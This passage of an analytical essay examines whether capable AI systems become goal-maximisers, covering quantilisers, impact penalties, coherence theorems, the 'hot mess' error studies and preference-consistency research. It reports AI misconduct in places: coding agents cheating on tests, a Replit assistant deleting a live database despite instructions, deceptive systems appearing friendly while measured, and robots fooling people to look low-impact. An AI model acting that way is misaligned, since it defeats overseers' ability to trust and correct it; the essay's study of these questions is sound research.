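The guarantee no longer rules out a disaster by the time the quantiliser has a reasonable chance of finding the brilliant plan. *Embedded Agency* compares the fraction to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to jobs that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better. They are much less useful for finding a cure that no human researcher is likely to think of.

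Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump resembles a quantiliser in that it selects from futures that could have happened anyway. Suppose the mother is rescued in one future in ten, and an explosion throws her clear in one in a million. If the pump resets 99% of the rescues and none of the explosions, she is still a thousand times more likely to be rescued than blown up. The pump becomes dangerous if its settings favour the explosion far more strongly than this, or if the user wishes for something that almost never happens.

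### What counts as an ordinary plan

The guarantee depends on the collection of plans the quantiliser draws from. Nobody eats a menu that includes 500 gallons of vinegar, so a quantiliser choosing from menus people really eat could never have given Dantzig his first diet. But a quantiliser could also draw from every possible outcome with equal probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes this case among the decision rules it studies. If disasters are common among those outcomes, limiting the increase in their probability to a factor of a hundred gives little protection.

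The penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour is a rough version of the same idea, because that behaviour starts out as an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this may fail because the imitator can't reliably predict what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to things no person would do. Further training then tends to strengthen simple behaviour that the imitator allows, rather than humanlike behaviour. The paper's experiments supported parts of this account, but the models were too weak to test it directly.

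The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which would treat an action as likely only if every plausible account of the people it learned from made that action likely. A system kept close enough to this imitator wouldn't try anything those people never tried. In 2024 nobody knew a practical way to build such an imitator, and the paper acknowledges that any system kept this close to human behaviour might also lose some of its superhuman ability.

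*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the score instead. When a system picks the best of several answers, the method subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's usual ones, because scores are least reliable for those answers. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for the ones that exploit the score. But a brilliant answer may also be unusual, and the method would penalise it in the same way.

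MIRI suggests that a quantiliser, unlike a satisficer, might avoid handing over to a maximiser, because it will rarely delegate to one if people rarely do. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that also quantilise. Which view is right depends on how people behave, and many programmers now routinely give hard jobs to AI agents, so delegation would not be rare among plans based on their habits.

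### One decision after another

A one in 10,000 chance of disaster may be acceptable for a single decision, but if a quantiliser makes 10,000 separate decisions at that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Someone following ordinary plans would have about a 1% chance over the same number of decisions.

The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* gave the example of trading on the stock market and making a new choice each day. Suppose a trader makes an unusually large bet one day in a hundred, and ten of these days in a row would crash the market. If the days are independent, the chance of this in any ten-day period is 1 in 10²⁰. A quantiliser that picks each morning from the top 1% of the trader's actions might make the large bet every time, which would make the crash certain. Each day's choice stays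 within its limit because it makes the bet at most 100 times more likely, but over ten days these increases multiply to a factor of 10²⁰.

The system could instead choose a single plan from the top 1% of ten-day plans. The chance of a crash could then be at most 100 in 10²⁰. But this also limits how much the system can improve on the trader, because it can make any ten-day plan at most a hundred times as likely as the trader would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard mathematical model of long sequences of decisions, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the right policy. It assumes that the hidden costs of separate decisions are independent, which is false when ten bets that are harmless individually cause a crash together.

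### Leaving everything else alone

The flood is bad because it changes so much besides the cauldron, so another approach is to penalise change. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky discussed giving the robot its usual score of 1 or 0 minus a measure of its impact on the world. He considered several measures and found a problem with each.

One proposal was to penalise the robot according to how many things its actions disturb. This might work while the robot knows little physics. Once it learns that moving anything very slightly affects everything else through gravity, every action gets the same penalty, whether it fills a bucket or causes a flood.

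A better measure compares the position of every particle with where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. MIRI's transcript lists three ways this could go wrong. A robot that cures someone's cancer might make sure that the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics as they would have been. It might also rearrange the atmosphere freely, because weather is so sensitive that any disturbance would have sent the molecules somewhere else anyway. Or it might try to make everything look as if it had done nothing, including by fooling people.

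In 2016 Yudkowsky thought nobody had a formal definition of low impact that matched what people mean by it. He noted that even a good definition would not rule out every perverse way of meeting a request, because some of them hardly change the world. Limiting impact can also make a system less useful, since people want a cure for cancer to have an enormous impact.

A reader of *Superintelligence 12* thought this overcomplicated a simple matter. The reader suggested asking for ten paperclips without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual, arguing that a machine able to understand "make ten paperclips" could understand the rest. But "as usual" is harder for a programmer to specify than a paperclip's shape and material, because it depends on which changes people care about. A language model could probably judge that quite well, and would not count curing a patient and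 then killing them as leaving things as they were. However, a system searching for plans that the model rates as low-impact would still have an incentive to find plans the model rates wrongly.

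## Whether greater intelligence makes a system a maximiser

Limiting a system's goals or effort would achieve little if intelligence itself turned systems into maximisers, because a satisficer or quantiliser would not stay one as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky and others have argued that intelligence has roughly this effect. Their argument starts from the fact that a clever trader can take money from anyone with circular preferences.

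### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap anything it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1, and it accepts. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat this until its money runs out. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

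An agent that ranks A above B and B above C is safe from this trader. If it starts with C, it might pay $1 to swap C for B and another $1 to swap B for A, but then it stops because it has the option it ranks highest.

A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If an agent already has A, paying $3 to end up with A again is dominated by keeping A and the $3. A coherence argument generalises from cases like this one to the claim that any agent whose choices fit no expected-utility ranking will accept avoidable losses.

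### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem behind these arguments comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has four assumptions, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

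- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

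An agent meets all four conditions exactly when someone could give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to staying at home, and we give Rome a value of 1 and home a value of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Paris and a 70% chance of Rome, otherwise home, then Paris is worth 0.7. These numbers predict other choices. An 80% chance of Paris, otherwise home, is worth 0.56, so the traveller will prefer it to an even chance of Rome or home, which is worth 0.5.

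The traveller does not have to do any of this arithmetic, or even know that the numbers exist. The theorem also does not limit what the traveller may want. Someone who preferred staying at home to Paris, and Paris to Rome, would satisfy its conditions equally well.

People often break the rules of expected utility theory. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of values fits both choices, because the first requires 11% of the value of $1 million to exceed 10% of the value of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite.

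### From consistency to a prediction about AI

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that many different theorems all point to expected utility. If we can't view an agent as maximising it, he argues, the agent must be harming itself somewhere by its own standards.

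The prediction about AI takes one more step. A sufficiently advanced agent would notice that it was accepting avoidable losses and would stop. It would therefore end up acting as if it maximised expected utility, however its makers had designed it. People couldn't expect to catch a superintelligence being inconsistent, because it would have found the mistake before they did. (It might leave a mistake alone if fixing it cost more than it was worth.)

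If this is right, premise 4 needs very little evidence about how anyone builds AI. Knowing that a system is highly intelligent would be enough to conclude that it chooses by score.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a system can maximise expected utility perfectly without being goal-directed. A system is goal-directed if it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes across changing circumstances.

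Any system can be described as a perfect maximiser of some utility function. We can list what the system would do after every possible history, meaning everything that might have happened up to that moment, and define a utility function that awards 1 point whenever the system does what is on the list and 0 whenever it does anything else. The system then gets the maximum score at every step. We therefore can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

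Shah's main example is a robot that just twitches until it breaks down. It isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, which might give it a reason to guard its power supply. Another of his agents always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Nobody can run a money pump on either of them, since neither seems to want anything. Shah adds that such a system could even be intelligent, since it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its twitches.

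By the same recipe, the agent that paid $3 to get A back can count as coherent, because it may have wanted exactly that series of trades. Travellers pay an airline to take them to Paris and then pay again to come home. They end up where they started with less money, but they don't feel cheated. The trades are a loss only if the agent cares about what it has at the end, which the coherence argument assumes without proof.

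Shah concludes that the danger comes from a slightly wrong goal, and that a slightly wrong utility function may be harmless. For example, if a utility function assigns a 1 or a 0 to every possible history of the world, and mistakenly assigns a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, the worst result of that mistake is a stubbed toe.

This is correct as a point of logic. Shah also accepts that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, and that a system with an explicit utility function written into it would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But these are facts about the people who build AI and their methods. They can support premise 4 only if they are argued for separately.

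### Telling whether a system has a goal

Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that Shah was technically right but had missed an important connection. We can describe anything as a maximiser, but the description is only sometimes useful. Someone playing against a chess program can best predict its next move by asking what they would do in its position if they wanted to win. A few lines of code that print "twitch" repeatedly are enough to predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then worked out that the robot "wants" to twitch would be far longer and no more accurate.

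Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. In his looser version, a system seems goal-directed to you if you predict it best by treating it as a maximiser. Shah answered that many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, and suggested that this is no reason for them to worry that laptops will take over the world.

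The laptop is a problem only for the looser version, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop does not depend on what its owner understands. But the stricter version is hard to apply, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than us to be easiest to predict as maximisers, but he does not argue for this there.

Later attempts at a measurable definition have had similar problems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition similar to Fernandez's, under which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its moves. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching hard. Even when a mouse does run to the cheese, its goal is unclear,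 because wanting that piece, any cheese, any food or only something yellow would all predict the same run.

Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about large models, because the networks were tiny and other researchers look for goals in a model's activity as it runs rather than in its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers should instead study how systems behave in realistic simulations.

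Goals are probably not sharply defined, but the maximiser worry can still apply when they are somewhat vague. If a mouse gets back into a shop each time someone blocks a hole, the shopkeeper has good reason to expect it again, even without knowing whether it wants cheddar in particular. Similarly, developers can often see that a system reliably finds ways to raise its score without being able to say exactly what, if anything, it wants.

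### A pressure towards goals

Shah's objection is about what coherence guarantees. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely. She also argued that a system can look consistent from outside and still be in conflict inside. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the arguing couple will probably settle the matter and drive off.

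She gives a similar example in which an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the original membership. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it really wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason, by its own standards, to make the weights consistent.

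Grace expects most such repairs to leave a system with roughly the same aims, which it then pursues less wastefully. If an agent is unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing something unrelated. Its actions then stop cancelling each other out. Similarly, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans wastes a lot of effort reversing its own decisions, and will get more done if it sticks to one plan.

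The pressure could come from the agent itself, from the people or training process that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Training is perhaps the clearest case. If developers score the circular trader by how much money it has left, each round costs it $3, so training will favour nearly any other behaviour. It would not favour a preference for exact sequences of trades, though such a preference is logically possible.

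Karwowski and Douglas (2026) proved a related result in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. They studied models that learn to predict sequences of actions and are then given a goal, which can make their behaviour incoherent in a particular way. They showed that training such a model further on its own actions, with rewards, reduces this incoherence and raises the total reward. This incoherence is a narrower flaw than circular preferences, but the result supports the idea that training for reward can make a system more consistent.

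Nobody knows how strong the pressure is in general. Grace points out that humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years. Her page for the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what an agent needs before it will reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to bother, be able to change its preferences, and see the loss as a reason to change them. An agent with circular preferences might instead conclude that since each swap was an improvement, losing $3 must be good.

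### What Shah and Ngo said in reply

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah said he thought Grace had misidentified the claim he was disputing. He agreed that a system that already cares about something reasonably simple has reason to pursue it consistently, but he rejected the step from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, cared about anything, and he could imagine a superintelligent expert system that only answered questions.

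Grace then suggested separating weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if something in it pushes towards certain outcomes at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The two of them agreed that coherence can push a system from weak goals towards strong ones, but can't give goals to a system that has none. Neither knew whether the push is substantial for any system with weak goals or only for those already close to being maximisers.

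This agreement makes premise 4 more plausible than Shah's objection alone would suggest. Developers train many systems to complete tasks, and a system that reliably completes tasks has at least weak goals in Grace's sense. For such systems, the important unknown is how strong the push is.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had a more basic objection: he thought Grace's claim was unclear rather than false. He didn't know what it meant for a real system to "become" an expected-utility maximiser, and doubted that anyone else did. He compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. You could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

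Daniel Kokotajlo, also an AI researcher, replied that health points could still be very useful. He said it would be a great advance if someone proved that the best way to treat a queue of casualties was to act as if each had a certain number of points, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo accepted that such a proof might help doctors choose whom to treat first. He was concerned about people who use utility functions to reason about how to design an AI, when its behaviour depends on concepts, instincts and desires that the theory does not describe.

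Ngo's warning seems right for anyone trying to design an AI's motives. It is a weaker objection to the maximiser worry, because a rough description can support a rough prediction. You can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen even if you don't know what it computes.

### Agents that don't rank everything

Thornley disputed an earlier step in the coherence argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, and does not concern avoidable losses. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley found no theorem proving that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is vulnerable to avoidable losses.

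Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still be unable to choose. In that case they have what he calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A gap in someone's preferences seems to make a money pump possible. Someone who owns an egg and a dollar might swap both for an album, since they prefer neither option to the other. They might then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and so lose a dollar for nothing.

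Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. The owner has given up the egg and the dollar, so they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so the rule never makes them act against their wishes. Thornley shows that an agent following this rule is immune to every money pump that targets incomplete preferences, provided that its firm preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent still can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

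Shah objected to Thornley's title and gave a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. He thought this result deserved to be called a coherence theorem. By the end of the exchange, they agreed on the mathematics and agreed that showing AI will have goals requires a separate argument.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave the strongest reply to Thornley in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had argued four years earlier that incomplete preferences were harmless, and had since changed his mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza, which they can swap when someone offers another, but only if both agree. They value three of the toppings as follows:

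| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a pair, they behave like one agent with preferential gaps, because John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni.

They could do better by signing a contract. John agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, each man's expected score rises by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has the same reason to commit to filling them, and will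 end up as a maximiser.

Thornley replied that the pair do badly only because they judge each swap by itself. An agent that looked ahead would see that it could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and would make both swaps without giving up its gaps. An agent that didn't look ahead would never know what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley responded that they can work with probabilities. If there is an even chance that pepperoni will be offered later, accepting anchovy is a gamble, and the agent can refuse any gamble it knows to be worse than another available one.

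Thornley conceded that far-sighted developers might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and that training might do so whether or not they intended it. He would rather they deliberately left gaps in the agent's preferences, because he hopes to use those gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

He seems to have the stronger argument about what agents must do to avoid losses. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can still exploit an objective. Someone who can't choose between the egg and the album will still take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. Similarly, a coding agent might have no view on whether fast code is better than readable code, and still cheat on a test whenever cheating improves its score without sacrificing anything else it cares about.

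### Capability without a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. He argues that very high capability could come from many bounded services rather than from one system pursuing one goal. For example, one service might translate documents, another might design circuits and a third might check the designs, each stopping when its task is done. The coherence argument would barely apply, because no single agent would be making all the choices.

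A bounded service can still exploit its objective, as Dantzig's diet program did, but that program could only recommend vinegar, and Dantzig was free to ignore it. Drexler's proposal therefore does more to weaken premise 3, which requires the system to carry out its plan, and premise 5, which requires that nobody can undo the result.

Services also need not stay separate. Each department of a company has a limited job, but the company as a whole can pursue profit persistently. If people connect AI services so that one sets tasks, others perform them and the results determine the next tasks, the combination may be goal-directed even if none of its parts is. People have a strong reason to connect services this way, because it saves them from coordinating the work themselves. Drexler's argument shows that intelligence can exist without a single maximiser, but not that people will choose to keep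 services separate.

### Too many options to search

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nothing could be a true maximiser in the real world, because there is too much to compute. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn over about 60 turns, which gives some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The open world has even more possibilities. A machine designed to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to account for termites, nesting birds, hurricanes and everything else that might go wrong, as well as how its remedies interact. For example, if it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would then have to prevent rust.

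Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on values that filter out most options before anyone examines them. Animals spit out bitter berries without calculating the risk of poison. Language models acquire their filters from human writing, which makes some next steps far more plausible than others. He thinks a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing it had learned would make that plausible. He concludes that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way the orthogonality thesis assumes.

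The calculation rules out a machine that compares every possible plan, but a maximiser chooses only among the options it has found. Chess programs pursue one fixed goal and beat the strongest human players while examining a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences.

Exploiting an objective can take very little search. The planner that gave up all its safety for output only needed to compare two options at a time, keeping its current allocation or moving one more unit of effort from safety to output. Twenty such comparisons would have taken it from its best result to its worst. Heylighen accepts that the harder developers push a system to maximise one value, the more likely it is to find and use loopholes. He expects such a system to be less creative and less intelligent, but it could still do a lot of damage within its reach.

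His point about filters is a better reason for optimism. A system that considers only steps people would find plausible resembles a quantiliser choosing from ordinary plans, and it will rarely come across a monstrous one. This protection lasts only as long as the filter, and developers often train a model for high scores after it has learned from human writing. In Gans's example, enough training for high scores turned a rare bad answer into the only one the model gave.

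## Whether more capable systems fail more consistently

Grace and Shah agreed that coherence could strengthen a weak goal, but neither knew how strong this effect was. If it is strong, systems should behave more like single-minded optimisers as they become more capable. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, conjectured the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. His first example was people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet but constantly pursue conflicting aims and sabotage themselves.

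Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the help of 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each of three groups (living things, organisations and AI models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

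The survey measured opinions, and the six people who ranked coherence often disagreed. Their instructions combined several criteria, including whether an entity seems to optimise one fixed utility function and whether it undermines itself. A thermostat does well on the first criterion because it has only one thing to do. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that clever entities might look incoherent just because their plans are harder to follow.

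Even if the conjecture is right, a less coherent system can still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the entity becomes five times as effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly objects that what matters is a system's influence on its surroundings. Humans, for example, may be less coherent than sea anemones, but they have damaged the ocean far more.

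### Two kinds of error

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four other researchers replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same on every attempt, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. Variance is the part that changes, as with a scale that gives a different reading each time you step on it. The two add up as follows:

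error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model fails the same way every time and approaches 1 as the failures become unpredictable. The researchers reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal would mostly show bias, while a hot mess would mostly show variance.

The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The models took two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a broad range of subjects). They also took SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix 500 real software problems and automatic tests check the result. Other questions concerned safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected.

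The software tests show most simply what the measure means. Suppose a model passes a particular test in a fraction p of its attempts. Its squared bias on that test is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p, which is just the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the chance that a model which has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt. Hägele and colleagues do not describe it this way, but it follows from their formula. (For the exams, they mainly used a version based on KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results.)

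### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that, on every task and with every model, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models think longer about hard questions, but differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain why longer attempts are less consistent. The researchers split the attempts at each question at that question's median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent.

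The comparison still does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Some answers take more steps to justify than others, so long attempts might spread over more answers for any model. When the researchers used a setting that makes models reason for longer, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the reason it struggles.

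Combining attempts also made the models more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging would help with an exam, but an agent cannot use it for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

Model size had mixed effects. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the questions that needed the least reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on those that needed the most. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

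Hägele and colleagues also trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Each model learned to imitate a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models finished closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so scatter made up a larger share of their remaining error. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

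### What a high score means

A model's error-incoherence can rise because the model has improved. The table shows this for a single software test. It also includes a different measure of consistency, (2p − 1)², from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Here p is the model's probability of success, so the measure is highest when the model always succeeds or always fails.

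| Attempts that succeed | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A model that improves from 50% to 99% becomes less coherent by one measure and more consistent by the other. This may explain some of the results on model size. On very hard questions, a larger model may sometimes succeed where a smaller one always fails, which raises its error-incoherence. On easy questions, it may stop making occasional mistakes, so that its remaining errors are mainly on questions it always gets wrong, which lowers its error-incoherence.

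*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay published soon after the paper, makes the same complaint using an imaginary model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model makes hardly any errors, but practically all of its error counts as incoherent because the squared bias is only a trillionth. The essay questions whether this is reassuring about the model's goals, and points out that a rock is extremely coherent by the same definition.

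The essay also objects that a consistent error need not come from a wrong aim. The smallest models in the valley experiment stopped short of the lowest point because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming elsewhere. Similarly, a student who gets every question about magnetism wrong is probably not trying to get them wrong. If bias in small models comes from a lack of ability, its disappearance in larger ones is little evidence of what a far more capable system would aim for.

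A commenter on the essay noted that variation can also be deliberate. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

Another commenter, David Johnston, defended the paper. He argued that an AI that became highly capable before it acquired the right goals would tend to fail by competently pursuing the wrong thing, in much the same way each time, so inconsistent errors are some evidence against that outcome. The essay's author replied that a deceptive system could also look inconsistent but friendly while being measured. Johnston's inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because nearly all the tasks had a correct answer and gave a model no reason to prefer a wrong one.

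The paper's theoretical argument is weaker still. Systems that optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to some rule), so the paper infers that nobody should expect AI to become an optimiser without considerable effort. The essay replies that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too, and developers have built plenty of them. Developers do not pick systems at random, and they are putting considerable effort into agents that can finish long tasks.

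The more practical claim that capable systems remain erratic has better support. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. They mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Their overall score also covers how well a model copes with faults and reworded instructions, and how well it predicts its own failures, but it does not measure what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve.

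### What the researchers conceded

One of the paper's authors replied to the essay, agreeing with some of its points and promising revisions. The author acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The team had studied whether a model's errors agree across separate attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

The latest version of *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces the term "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", but the abstract listed by the ICLR conference has the original term. The team's blog post originally called the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals the models weren't trained to pursue. It now calls them "a piece of evidence" and describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The revised abstract still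 stresses the settings in which larger models were more incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues make a more important concession to the maximiser worry, about badly specified objectives. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training objective rewards, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments, since the correct answer to a chemistry question is also the one people want. But where developers specify an objective badly, they worry that the second gap will come to dominate, because variance and the first gap should both shrink towards zero as models become more capable.

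Suppose a coding agent's training rewards it for passing tests, and some of the tests are easy to cheat. While the agent is unskilled, most of its failures are ordinary mistakes. As it improves, it makes fewer of them, and cheating accounts for a larger share of its remaining failures. Hägele and colleagues conclude that if capable AI is likely to be a "hot mess" that fails inconsistently, researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals.

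This leaves much of the original worry in place. Bostrom's paperclip machine and Yudkowsky's smile machine both pursue goals that came from their makers' mistakes. The hot mess results are more relevant to a different fear, that a system will develop a goal its training never rewarded and pursue it consistently.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks for coherence in what models choose rather than in how they fail. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

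Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and the value these models placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results.

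Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models tended to be more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Bostrom's argument about fixed goals would predict. However, the researchers stress that this does not show that models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to oppose gaining power by coercion more strongly.

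A consistent ranking does not show that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A film critic may rank 500 films without contradiction and have no plans to make a film. Most of the choices in *Utility Engineering* also had no consequences for the model.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave each choice a consequence by making models do the task they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, with scores from 12 to 57 on an intelligence index. In one experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, and in another they chose which of two professional tasks to begin. As capability rose, circular preferences again became rarer and preferences became stronger.

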